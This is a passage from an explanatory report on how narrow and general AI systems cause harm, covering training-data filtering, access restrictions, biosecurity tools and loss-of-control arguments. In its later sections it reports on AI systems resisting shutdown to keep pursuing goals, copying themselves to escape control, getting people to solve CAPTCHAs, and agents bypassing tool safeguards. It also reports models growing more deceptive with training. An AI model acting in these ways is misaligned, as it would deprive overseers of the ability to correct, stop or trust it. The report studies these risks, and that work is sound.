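The effect was hard to measure because a model can beat chance on the WMDP questions without knowing the answers. Each question has four options, so guessing should score 25%, but always choosing the longest option scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer separately, without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no apparent loss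 on ordinary tests, including tests of common sense, reading comprehension and 53 subjects outside biology.

The two kinds of model had the same size and design and nearly the same general scores, but different amounts of hazardous knowledge. Neither an index of general ability nor the label "general-purpose" would have shown this difference.

The models were weak, though. The unfiltered one scored only about 50% on the original WMDP questions, barely more than it would have by always picking the longest answer, so it had fairly little hazardous knowledge to lose. A much larger model might piece the knowledge together from what the filter missed.

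Rathi and Radford found the opposite trend, at least among small models. They also used a harmless stand-in for a dangerous ability, trying to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They filtered individual tokens as well as whole documents, because a model can learn from fragments. GPT-2, for example, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages.

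The largest model trained with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. When whole documents were removed instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both gaps widened as the models got larger. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored around chance, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. But the largest of these models is tiny by current standards, and the trend may not continue in larger ones.

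### Does the ignorance last?

Anyone can train an open-weight model further, so filtering its training data is of limited use if further training quickly restores the missing knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on text about the removed topics, the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens. That was more than ten times as much as models protected by the best methods applied after the original training could withstand. Further training on unrelated encyclopaedia text restored none of the knowledge.

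This protection is modest in absolute terms, since 300 million tokens is about 0.06% of the original training data. O'Brien and colleagues think good data may be a bigger obstacle than computing power. Creating the WMDP data and tests cost more than $200,000, and they expect dangerous material to be harder to assemble than a harmless stand-in. Nobody has measured how much harder, so the protection could be much better or worse in practice than in the experiment.

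The filter also did little to stop the models from using information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used another language model to help write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models lacked the facts, but they answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract, because they could still read a technical passage and draw an answer from it.

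This matters for any model that can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could look up the information themselves, so the model might add little. That is only partly reassuring, because a novice may not know which paper to look for or how to combine it with others.

### Biological models without viruses

Developers have used the same approach in specialised models. The developers of Evo 2, the genome model, trained it on about 9 trillion letters of DNA from across the living world but left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, other animals and plants. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* gives ethical and safety risks as the reason. ScienceBlog reports that Evo 2 did no better than chance on some tasks involving the excluded viruses, and that its developers judged its attempts to produce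 proteins from such viruses "effectively random".

Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, describe a later study in which further training gave Evo 2 a modest ability to make predictions about a human virus. They conclude that filtering alone isn't enough. But the study had no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so it can't show how much ability the filtering had removed or how much the further training restored.

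*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) made the missing comparison with a different family of models. A protein language model learns to fill in hidden amino acids in a protein, much as a text model fills in words. The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on all the data and some without viral proteins. In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein, and the researchers compared the rankings with laboratory measurements.

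For viral proteins, the correlation with the measurements rose by 0.196 from the smallest to the largest unfiltered model, but by only 0.071 across the filtered models. For all other proteins it rose by about 0.23 in both cases, so the models hardly needed viral proteins to learn about the others. Most of the loss on viral proteins came from a single family of viruses, and some other families showed almost none.

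Further training on the missing proteins restored nearly all the lost performance, and the computing cost was at most about $80 even for the largest model. Someone would still need suitable data and the skill to use it. Since developers usually publish the weights of biological models, filtering their training data mainly hinders people who lack that data or skill.

### Rare knowledge and ordinary skills

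Filtering training data seems to work better against dangerous knowledge than against harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues discuss earlier experiments in which models trained without toxic or otherwise harmful text were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than models that had seen such text. They suspect that this is because propensities, such as a readiness to insult people, don't depend on precise information. A model can learn scientific facts, by contrast, only from the small share of documents that contain them. Bengio and colleagues similarly find in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that filtering seems more effective against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours.

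The same reasoning suggests that a developer can remove a dangerous ability more easily in virology than in hacking. Knowing why a virus won't grow in a particular cell culture depends on facts from a specialised literature, which a developer can remove from the training data without much harm to the rest of the model. Hacking draws largely on skills that a model practises on ordinary programs, as the case of Mythos Preview suggests. Removing every article about hacking would leave most of that practice in place, and the developer couldn't remove the programs as well without losing the model's usefulness as a programming assistant.

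Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters built mainly for programming, reasoning and agentic work, is a partial test of whether this is possible. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), its developers excluded operational cyber-attack material, such as exploit collections, malware source code and descriptions of attackers' methods, from the training data and trained the model to refuse harmful cyber requests.

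Beam could still do some hacking. The security firm Irregular supplied 50 challenges that each required a model to break into a practice system and recover a hidden piece of text. Beam solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges and about half of the 21 medium ones, but not the single expert one. It solved the second-highest number of hard challenges among the models compared. Overall, it did better than the other Western open models but worse than the leading open ones. Reflection AI considers Beam capable of assisting with standard attacks, but not of carrying out a difficult intrusion alone.

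These results are only weak evidence that much of the skill comes from programming practice. Reflection AI gives no scores for a version of Beam trained with the excluded material, so the filter may have removed a lot of ability or hardly any. It's also unclear at which stage the developers applied the filter. The safety filters the company lists for pretraining cover duplicates, personal data and content unsuitable for work, and it says filters for individual harms will come later.

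That list includes no filter for hazardous biology either, and Beam's biology scores are high. On a test of laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, it got 61% of questions exactly right, the best result of 13 open models, although four others were within a percentage point. The test's makers put expert biologists at no more than 31%. Reflection AI doesn't think this adds materially to the risk from models already available. But the evidence for filtering is much stronger in biology than in cyber, so Beam's developers may have put their effort where it was least likely to work.

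The argument about rare knowledge needs a correction, though. Filtering seems to work when the remaining data can't teach the same thing, however common the subject is. Medicine is common on the web, yet Rathi and Radford filtered it out without noticeably damaging their models' knowledge of biology. Maiwald and colleagues also have some evidence for this. In their larger models, filtering did more damage to predictions of how well a viral protein works than to predictions of how stable it is. One likely reason is that stability depends on much the same physics in every protein, so a model can still learn about it from non-viral proteins.

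If this is right, filtering can remove some of the abilities needed for biological attacks and some of those needed for cyber attacks, but not all of either. A model trained without any virology would still be able to plan an experiment, work out why it failed and write code to analyse the results, because these are ordinary skills. Cyber attacks depend partly on specialised knowledge, such as how a particular defence works. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes information about both kinds of attack in what careful data selection can limit. It also warns that experiments with pretraining data are expensive, prone to error and slow to give results. This may be why there is so little evidence on cyber, where a proper test would mean training a strong programming model twice, with and without the security material.

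### Restricting access instead

A developer can also leave a dangerous ability in the model and control who can use it. In June 2026, Anthropic released two models with the same weights. It limited Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of vetted partners, initially ones that defend critical software, and released Claude Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.

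The safeguards are separate classifiers that detect risky topics. When they flag one in Anthropic's apps, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. On ExploitBench, which scores how far a model gets towards a working exploit, Mythos 5 completed 78% of the possible steps and Opus 4.8 completed 40%. When Anthropic ran the test on Fable 5, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts. Anthropic therefore treats Fable 5 as roughly equal to Opus 4.8 at cyber tasks, even though it has the same weights as Mythos 5.

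Someone who tested only the public product would badly underestimate what the model can do. The public is protected only if the classifiers work, the vetting is sound and the weights stay secret. Anthropic considers its cyber safeguards extremely difficult to break, though not impossible. It is less confident about biology. It judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for help with novel biological and chemical weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thinks a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of obtaining the unrestricted biological abilities, for instance by stealing the weights.

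Restricting access to a model lets defenders use its dangerous ability. If Anthropic had somehow removed its model's skill at finding flaws, its partners couldn't have used the model to fix their software. Developers can't restrict access to an open-weight model, so filtering matters more there, even if it gives limited protection.

Some proposals combine the two approaches. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a model without hazardous knowledge and give vetted users a database of that knowledge, since their filtered models could use information in the prompt. Maiwald and colleagues describe methods that confine knowledge of a hazardous subject to a small part of the network during training. The developer can then delete that part for the public version and keep it for trusted users. The two versions would have different abilities in their weights, unlike Fable 5 and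 Mythos 5. Both proposals work only if developers can separate the dangerous ability from the rest of the model, so they are more promising for virology than for hacking.

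## What serious harm can narrow systems do?

Plenty of dangerous software would remain even if developers removed the most dangerous knowledge from every general-purpose model. Specialised systems already design molecules, write the genomes of viruses and pick out targets for missiles. Several of them may be counterexamples to the claim that narrow systems are safe. The best-known candidates come from chemistry and biology and have so far hurt nobody. The clearest damage has come from weapons and from ordinary trading software.

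### A drug-design system in reverse

A drug company can use one AI model to propose new molecules and others to predict how each would behave in the body. A scoring rule combines the predictions, adding points if a molecule looks likely to treat a disease and subtracting them if it looks poisonous. In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that they had changed their company's rule to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. The system listed about 40,000 candidate molecules in under six hours.

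*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of drug-discovery methods, reports that the list included known chemical-warfare agents and new structures that the system predicted would be more toxic. Urbina and colleagues made none of these compounds. They published the result as a warning and left out the operational details.

The experiment showed how easily someone who already has such a system can redirect it to design poisons. The system needed no new information to do this, because it must already be able to predict which molecules are toxic in order to avoid them. Filtering toxicity data out of the training set is therefore much less attractive than filtering dangerous material out of a chatbot's, because a drug-design system trained without that data would propose more drugs that harm patients.

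The experiment did not show that the new molecules are as toxic as predicted, and such predictions tend to be least reliable for molecules unlike any in the training data. The known agents on the list suggest that the scoring tracked toxicity to some degree, but information about those agents is already public. Although the experiment is good evidence about design, it provides no evidence about the later steps, because a list of molecules doesn't include instructions for making them, sources for the ingredients or ways to handle the product safely.

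### Viruses from a genome model

Chan and colleagues point out that designing a working protein, writing a whole genome, building a viable organism from it and building a hazardous one are different achievements. Urbina's system only produced designs. Genome models have since designed viable viruses, though only ones that infect bacteria.

In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues used AI to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Their template was ΦX174, which infects *E. coli* and has a genome of about 5,400 letters, compared with about 3 billion in the human genome. Even a genome this short is harder to design than a protein, because its genes and control sequences all have to work together and a single mutation can disable the whole virus (Asimov Press, *AI-Designed Phages*).

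The team used fine-tuned versions of Evo 2 and its predecessor, Evo 1. *AI Is Learning to Write Genetic Code* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the models produced about 700,000 designs, and that the team synthesised the 285 that looked most promising. Sixteen of these became working phages. Some were better than ΦX174 at infecting *E. coli*, and a mixture of them quickly overcame bacteria that had become resistant to ΦX174. The team was aiming for this result because doctors would like to use phages where antibiotics fail.

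The models needed human help. Stanford University's *AI designs a novel E. coli killer* (2026) describes how King built a framework for choosing which designs to test, based on the traits of ΦX174 and its relatives. DNA is still expensive to make, so the team could test only a small share of the designs. Without the framework, it would have had to choose 285 out of 700,000 more or less blindly.

Pappas's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?* also reports that the new phages are more than 90% similar to certain known phages and endanger only *E. coli*. Evo 2's training data excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants, and Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen and researchers then confirmed that it worked. A human pathogen would also need several traits that a phage infecting bacteria in a dish does not,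 such as the ability to spread between people.

Experts disagree about how worrying this is. CIDRAP's *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards* reports a commentary by Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University. They write that AI can now compose viral genomes but the governance to steer it safely does not exist, and that nobody should use the method to generate viruses that infect people, animals or plants. Brian Hie, who created Evo 2, defends its open release. He told Stanford University that existing pathogens are a greater risk than AI designs because they are easier to obtain and produce, and that developers can build safety checks into AI but not into evolution.

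Hie's comparison with existing pathogens seems right for now, but it would fail if models learned to design pathogens worse than those found in nature. Allison Berke of the research organisation RAND told Pappas that nobody has a good sense of how quickly this ability is progressing. Hie's argument about safety checks is weaker, because anyone can download Evo 2 and train it further, and additional training easily undid the filtering in protein language models.

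### Proteins that screening missed

Most people who wanted to turn a digital design into a physical threat would have to order DNA from a company that makes it. Many of these companies voluntarily screen orders, mainly by checking for similarity to known dangerous sequences. But protein design tools can rewrite a protein's sequence while roughly preserving its shape, which largely determines what the protein does.

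In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues tested whether screening software would detect such rewritten versions of hazardous proteins, and thousands got through. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* reports that, for every protein tested, at least one screening system missed some of the variants. Wittmann's team did not make the proteins, so they couldn't tell how many would still have been harmful.

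The researchers worked discreetly on a fix for ten months before publishing. Microsoft's *researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat* reports that DNA companies around the world received the fix. The repaired software flagged 97% of the rewritten sequences.

The remaining 3% may matter less than it appears to. In a later laboratory study with harmless proteins, the design tools seemed unable to produce proteins that both still worked and differed enough to get past the updated software. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) describes that result and adds a harder test, in which the software was given only short fragments of each sequence. Two of the four screening tools worked well unchanged. Of the other two, one missed too many hazardous sequences and one raised too many false alarms, but upgraded versions of both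 did better.

Wittmann and colleagues expect this kind of screening to become less effective as design tools improve. It checks for resemblance to entries on the list, so it would miss a working protein that resembled none of them. Current design tools largely cannot make such a protein. Software that predicts what an unfamiliar sequence would do might catch one, but none is ready for use.

The defenders closed most of the gap by changing the software that screens orders before a design is physically made. They didn't have to change the design tools, many of which were already public and couldn't be recalled. How dangerous those tools were therefore depended partly on how good the screening software was. The 97% figure still applies only to orders that a company chooses to screen.

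### How many tools are of concern?

Three striking cases don't show how common dangerous biological tools are. RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tried to find out for their Global Risk Index, which they published in 2025. Chan and colleagues report that the search found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. (RAND Europe's Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, gives a slightly higher count of 1,131.)

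The index's authors chose 57 state-of-the-art tools for a closer look. The tools fell into eight categories, including protein engineering, vaccine design and the prediction of pathogens' properties. The assessors considered what each tool could contribute to misuse, and also how mature it was and how easily people could get hold of it. They combined these judgments into a composite score, which put each tool into one of three classes:

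| Class | Response the index recommends | Tools | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | action | 13 | 23% |
| Amber | consider action, case by case | 15 | 26% |
| Remainder | no immediate action | 29 | 51% |

The number of Red and Amber tools comes from RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, which describes a planned successor that will keep the ratings up to date. Several of the Red tools can predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen escape immunity. Researchers want these predictions to design vaccines, so this is another case where the same knowledge is both useful and dangerous.

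Of the 13 potentially dangerous tools in the index's Red class, 8 (61.5%) are fully open source. This often-quoted figure is partly a product of the scoring, because availability counts towards the score, so an open tool is more likely to end up Red than an equally capable closed one. More informatively, the assessors found no correlation between how useful a tool was for misuse and how accessible it was, which suggests that developers don't generally restrict the tools that most need restricting. Another survey, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found safeguards of any kind on only 3% of 375 biological tools.

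Outsiders can't check the ratings and have to trust the assessors, because the index doesn't name the tools they assessed. In *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) interpret this as a deliberate choice to avoid pointing attackers towards the tools, which seems sensible. A Red rating is a judgment that a tool deserves attention, not a demonstration that anyone could cause severe harm with it.

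The 13 Red tools make up about 1.2% of the 1,107. The true share could be higher, since about 1,050 of the tools were not assessed in the same way, though those were presumably less advanced on the whole. Even among tools that work directly on biology, the known share of serious concern is small. That fits the claim that narrow systems are seldom dangerous, but the 13 tools count against the stronger claim that narrow systems are safe. Smith, Rose and colleagues call biological tools "narrow but highly capable" in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, written for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Anyone who classes them as general-purpose could not count these 13 as evidence about narrow systems.

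### Who can use them?

Sceptics reply that such tools help only people who already have expertise and a laboratory. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, explains that users often have to choose the right tool, prepare its inputs, run it from a command line, write extra code, interpret technical output and combine several tools. The laboratory work comes after that. The phage team had these skills, and 269 of its 285 chosen designs still failed.

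A chatbot could in principle supply the missing expertise, but early studies found little sign that it did. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that every study comparing language models with ordinary internet access reported no significant increase in risk. In one RAND exercise, 45 people with varying expertise worked on plans for a biological attack, and the plans of groups with a language model did not score significantly higher than those of groups without one. These results are out of date because they concern models that mostly answered questions, while current models can work as agents and run other software.

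Specialists often say that language models let more people do what experts already can, while biological design tools extend what experts can do. *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology* makes this distinction. An agent that operates a design tool for its user could do both.

There is now fair evidence that agents can operate these tools. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents and found that they could choose biological tools and begin to use them. It didn't establish how good the resulting designs would be, and it recommends testing that next.

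SecureBio went further in its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, the agent had to rebuild a published biological AI tool from the paper describing it. On average, its versions recovered 82% of the original's reported performance. In another, it had to carry out a protein-design project, from retrieving a structure to checking the finished design. It did better than the other models on every task it attempted, but it refused the highest-level planning. SecureBio's biologists judged that it gave even experts meaningful help with work that could be misused, although a person still had to make up for its limited judgment and perspective.

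The 82% result is a problem for anyone who hopes to control a dangerous tool by restricting access, because an agent may be able to rebuild most of the tool if the method is public. But 82% is an average, so some copies may be poor, and the missing 18% might be what made a given tool useful.

Ordinary users, unlike SecureBio, also face OpenAI's biological-risk filters, but these can be overcome. In a separate test of its safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refused over 90%.

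*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models, run as agents, with human experts on three tasks: designing DNA fragments for assembly, writing code for a laboratory robot, and getting a design past DNA-order screening. The experts had a doctorate in a relevant field or equivalent experience, and up to five hours per task without AI help. On average, the experts scored 33%, 20% and 22%. Excluding models that refused a task altogether, the agents beat the median expert on all three. The agents were weakest on screening, for which no published protocol exists. Five hours is short for an unfamiliar problem, and the experts might have caught up with more time.

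In a real laboratory, an older OpenAI model wrote code for a robot to join pieces of DNA. All three experiments succeeded after a person passed the error messages to the model and it corrected its code. But the procedure was routine and used a commercial kit, and a person had set up the equipment.

The reply to the sceptics is therefore strong for computer work and much weaker for laboratory work. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which, on biosecurity tasks that needed no laboratory, novices with a language model were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The randomised laboratory trial found only modest gains in novices' progress, though some researchers think the difficulty of laboratory work is overstated as a barrier. Chan and colleagues also suspect that people with some university biology may gain more than complete beginners, since they can ask better questions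 and recognise bad answers. If so, the most worrying group is the many people who know some biology but have never used a protein-design tool.

Agents may also weaken protections on the tools, since a good coding agent has much of the skill needed to retrain a filtered model. The Frontier Model Forum brief warns that agents may ignore, bypass or disable safeguards inside individual tools. It recommends testing agents and tools together, because testing either alone could miss what they can do in combination.

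General agents have not made specialised tools redundant. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, finds that purpose-built biological tools still outperform large biological models on specific tasks. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience said he expects people to send biology questions to agents that will call on a suite of narrow tools. If that happens, it would make little sense to ask whether the danger came from the narrow system or the general one.

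### Weapons and a trading program

Outside biology, narrow systems have already done serious damage, sometimes by design. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone activates it. Israel's Harpy, a small uncrewed aircraft from the late twentieth century, can only circle an area, search for enemy radar signals and dive into their source.

The Harpy's makers built it to destroy things, so nobody needs a dangerous-capability evaluation to discover that it can. The important unknowns with a weapon are who will fire it, at whom, and how often it will hit the wrong target. Most worries about general-purpose models, by contrast, concern abilities that the developer didn't intend or didn't notice.

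Narrowness can itself cause some of those mistakes. A weapon that recognises only radar signals can't detect whether the radar is beside a hospital. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence system classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The Patriot was highly automated, but people were still in charge of it. Its crew had very little time to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen in the jet. A system with a broader grasp of the situation might have identified the Tornado as a friendly aircraft on its way home, though it might also have made other mistakes.

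A single weapon of this sort usually kills a few people at most. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that the greater danger is scale, because a small group could launch a very large number of weapons if they don't each need an operator. His argument depends on cheap hardware and reliable targeting, but it doesn't require the weapons to be any more general.

Knight Capital, an American trading firm, had no harmful purpose, and the software that ruined it wasn't AI in the modern sense. According to a 2013 order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Knight's staff had installed new code for handling customers' orders on only seven of eight servers. When the stock market opened on 1 August 2012, a signal meant for the new code activated a disused function on the eighth.

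That function split a large order into many small ones and should have stopped once the order was filled. But years earlier, Knight had moved the part of the program that kept count, so the function could not detect that the order was complete. It kept buying and selling for about 45 minutes, making more than 4 million trades while processing 212 customer orders. Engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the other seven servers, which activated the old function there too.

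Knight initially estimated its loss at about $440 million, or nearly $10 million a minute. The Commission later put it at more than $460 million. Knight needed emergency investment to survive and merged with a competitor the following year.

The faulty function was simpler than a chess program. On a test server it would have lost no money, but Knight had connected it to live markets, where it traded with the firm's own money and had no automatic limit to stop it. Its speed added to the harm, since a human trader making the same mistake would have made a few hundred bad trades before somebody noticed.

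The $440 million loss and the record of automated weapons are enough to show that narrow systems can cause serious harm, although the loss killed nobody and was far less serious than a pandemic would be. The biological cases concern much larger possible harms, but only some of the steps towards such a harm have been documented so far.

### What determines the harm?

A narrow system's capability is a surprisingly poor guide to the damage it can do. Stockfish plays chess better than any person, but chess moves can't hurt anyone. Even a mediocre system that predicts toxicity, immunity or the location of a radar may deserve more attention than a superhuman one in a harmless domain, because its predictions can be used to hurt people.

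The harm a system can do within its domain depends heavily on what it is connected to. Urbina's system produced a list on a company computer. The same program would be far more worrying if it were linked to an automated laboratory that made whatever it proposed, and a person might have less chance to intervene. Connections can also reduce harm, as the repaired DNA screening did. In Knight's case, a simple spending limit between the software and the market would have reduced a disastrous loss to a minor one.

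The user matters most when a tool is hard to operate. The phage team used a genome model to produce a possible treatment for resistant infections. A malicious expert could use such a model for a different goal, while a malicious novice would probably fail without help. The user mattered much less in the case of Knight's software, because everyone there wanted it to stop.

A tool's risk can therefore change while the tool stays the same. Anyone with a capable agent may now be able to use a design program that only a few hundred specialists could operate in 2024, and the agent may also connect it to other programs or to a laboratory that accepts orders online. A risk rating that assumed expert users would then be out of date.

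Narrowness still makes the assessor's job easier, because a narrow system's description usually makes clear which field to test. But an assessor who looks only at a system's purpose will misjudge some systems. Urbina's system was built to find safer medicines, and to do that it had to predict whether a molecule was poisonous.

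## Which dangers require generality?

When people say that some dangers require generality, they usually mean loss of control. In a loss of control, an AI system works against the people responsible for it, and they can no longer correct it or shut it down. None of the narrow systems that have caused harm tried to stop people from switching them off. Knight Capital's software, for example, kept trading because the engineers couldn't find the fault, but the software did nothing to hide it from them.

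### Why resisting control takes breadth

A system that pursues a goal over time can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and has more money and computing power. *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion* (Krakovna, 2015) draws on work by Steve Omohundro to argue that sufficiently advanced systems would by default tend to preserve themselves and their objectives and acquire resources, whatever those objectives were. Such a system would have a reason to preserve itself even if it didn't fear death or dislike people, because it couldn't finish its task if somebody turned it off.

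The argument also assumes that developers will sometimes give a system the wrong goal. This is already easy to do with narrow systems. Krakovna describes a program that was supposed to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. Instead, it built a makeshift radio that picked up such a signal from nearby computers.

Generality matters to this argument mainly once people notice the problem and try to intervene. To resist them, the system has to know that they can switch it off, predict what would make them do so, plan across computers, money and organisations, and adapt when something unexpected happens. In a well-known thought experiment, a chess program breaks into other computers to get more computing power. Stockfish, a real chess program, will never do this, however well it plays, because it has no information about computers, their owners or anything else outside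 the game.

Krakovna expects that a general system with internet access could copy itself onto thousands of machines and become very hard to shut down. She points out that ordinary computer viruses, which are very narrow, are already a serious problem of this kind. But a virus usually repeats the same few tricks, so defenders can study one copy and write a fix that works against the rest. A system that could read about the fix and change its methods would be much harder to remove.

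Breadth also makes a system harder to prepare for. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't predict its moves, since otherwise they could have beaten the world champion themselves. But they could be confident that it would make chess moves that tended towards winning. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky contrast Deep Blue with a system that acts in thousands of contexts, including some nobody has yet encountered. Engineers can list what might go wrong inside a nuclear reactor and design for it, but nobody could write a complete list for such a system.

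Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) names six "superpowers" that would help an AI system take control of the world. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 8*, they are strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research, making money and improving its own intelligence. This is a demanding list, but a system could have all six and still lack most human abilities, such as writing poetry or folding laundry.

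An AI could also pay for some of the skills it lacked. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an OpenAI model that found a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out software. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, suggest that an uncontrolled system might pay people or companies to do physical work. Bengio and colleagues doubt that there will be a definite "AGI moment", because systems are already superhuman at some tasks and weak at others. They expect the risk to rise steadily as particular abilities such as persuasion and hacking improve.

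Transformer's claim that loss of control requires AGI is therefore too strong. The argument supports only the weaker claim that a system needs a fairly broad combination of skills to escape control. Nobody has established which combination would be enough, and that presumably depends on how well people defend themselves.

### Autonomy and skill

Breadth isn't enough on its own either. The physicist Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, separates three properties that people often run together when they talk about AGI. Autonomy is how independently a system acts, generality is the breadth of what it can do, and intelligence is its competence at cognitive tasks. He locates the greatest danger where all three are high. Applied roughly to some familiar cases, his definitions give ratings like these:

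| | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | low | low | high |
| Harpy, the radar-seeking weapon | high | low | low |
| AlphaZero playing Go | high, within the game | low | high |
| GPT-4 as a chatbot | low | high | medium |
| A skilled person | high | high | high |

AlphaZero could not escape human control because, although it chooses its own moves, it can only play board games such as Go. The GPT-4 chatbot has much broader knowledge, but it could not escape either, because it only acts when someone sends it a message.

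Aguirre describes an overlap between the three properties but gives no formula. Suppose each property has a score from 0 to 1, and the danger depends on the product of the three scores. A system with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.081, while a system with 0.5 on everything gets 0.125. If the danger works anything like this, a fairly mediocre all-round agent could be more worrying than a brilliant system that scores very low on one property. Tests for record-breaking performance would tend to miss the mediocre agent.

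In March 2025, Aguirre wrote that only people combined all three properties, and that most AI systems couldn't carry out complex plans that required high accuracy. That was fair at the time but is now out of date. About a year later, the general-purpose model Mythos Preview could sometimes complete the simulated attack on a company network.

The label "general" therefore covers only one of the three properties that matter for loss of control. Developers can also limit the other two. Bengio and colleagues list several ways to make an agent safer, including narrowing its knowledge, restricting its actions and limiting how far ahead it can plan.

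Aguirre's test is less helpful for misuse. A biological design tool scores low on autonomy and generality, but a malicious expert can supply both. Aguirre thinks society can govern the risks from tools as it governs those from other powerful technologies. The repair to DNA-screening software is an encouraging example.

### A general system without goals

If the danger requires autonomy as well as breadth, developers might avoid it by building a system with broad knowledge but no goals. Bengio and colleagues propose such a system, called Scientist AI. It would have a world model that generates theories to explain the available data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. Because the system would have no goal in the world, it would have no reason to protect itself.

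They argue that any question has one correct probability given a particular body of evidence. Training would push the system towards that probability, and more computing power would bring it closer. They contrast this with current systems, citing experiments in which models with more training became more prone to deception.

Even a system that only answers questions can affect the world. A forecast of an election result might change how people vote, and a system could in principle learn to make forecasts that come true because it made them. Bengio and colleagues would therefore ask the system to predict what would happen in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no influence, which removes any advantage from trying to steer events.

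If Scientist AI works as its designers hope, it would show that a system can be very general without posing a risk of escape. But they acknowledge that somebody could easily turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it how to achieve a goal, carrying out its answer and reporting what happened. A short program could do the asking and reporting, much as scaffolding does for language models. This wouldn't change the model's weights, so testing the model alone couldn't show whether it would become part of an agent.

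People also have strong reasons to make that change. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that "tool AIs", which only supply information, will lose out to agents. He expects tool AIs to be less valuable because a person has to approve and carry out every action, which is slow and expensive. He also expects them to be less intelligent because agents can decide what to look at, try things and learn from the results.

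He seems to be right about value. The leading companies now train their models to work as agents because customers want them to. His claim about intelligence has held up less well, since language models learned most of what they know by predicting text, which involves no action. Developers then added agency through further training and software. This is concerning because it suggests that developers can easily add agency once a model knows enough. *LLMs as a planning overhang* makes a related argument, that language models without goals pose no direct threat but would give later agents a head start.

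A tool might also recommend that its owner turn it into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* describes asking a tool for the best plan to achieve some goal with the resources its owner has. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be cleverer and faster than anyone on the staff, so the best plan could be to let the tool run things. This could happen even if the tool has no goal of its own, as long as it answers the question well and the owner takes its advice.

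### Many services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler questioned whether anyone needs a general agent. He described "comprehensive AI services", in which many separate systems would each do a limited job with limited resources and then stop. Some of these services would develop and test new ones, so people could order a system for a task that no existing system could do. Together, the services could eventually do everything a general agent could, without any of them having long-term plans for the world.

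To help design a new drug, one service could search the scientific literature, another could propose molecules, a third could predict which were toxic, and a fourth could check the others' work for mistakes. People would choose the goal and decide what to do with the results. A service that predicts toxicity has nothing to gain from staying switched on, and its users can check its predictions against a rival product's.

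Drexler's alternative shows that wide abilities don't logically require a unified agent, but it is less successful as a forecast of how companies would build AI. A large pretrained model turned out to be a cheap starting point for many different services, so the literature search and the error-checking in the drug example might well use the same general-purpose model with different instructions. If that model has a flaw, the services that depend on it may all fail together, so using one to check another is less reliable than it seems.

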